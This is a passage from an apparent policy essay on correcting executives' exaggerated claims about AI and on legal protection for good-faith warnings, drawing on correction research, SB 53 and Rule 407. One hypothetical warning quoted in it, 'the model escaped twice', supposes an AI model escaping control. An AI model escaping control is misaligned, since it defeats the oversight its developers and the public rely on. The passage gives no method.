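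Better evidence supports correcting an error where it was made. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) combined the results of many experiments and found that corrections reduce false beliefs but don't eliminate them. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the error, and worse after a delay. Executives who exaggerate on a podcast should therefore correct the claim themselves, quickly, and ask the host to add the correction to the episode. A press office statement a week later will probably be less effective.

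Legal protection for good-faith warnings is the hardest proposal to assess. Research on forecasts suggests that it would lead executives to say more, but no court is known to have applied SB 53's exemption, and a company could abuse a broad exemption by including reassurances in a warning. A narrower rule could protect a warning such as "the model escaped twice" but not a reassurance such as "we've fixed it", since the public mainly needs protection from false reassurance.

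Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence is a partial precedent. If a company repairs a dangerous staircase after someone falls, the injured person generally can't use the repair to prove that the company was negligent. The rule exists so that companies won't put off repairs for fear of lawsuits. Congress could treat warnings about AI similarly, but families like the Raines would lose some of the little public evidence they have of what a company's leaders knew. A compromise would let a plaintiff use a warning to prove knowledge, but not as the only basis for punitive damages. Nobody has tested whether that would be enough to keep executives giving such warnings.
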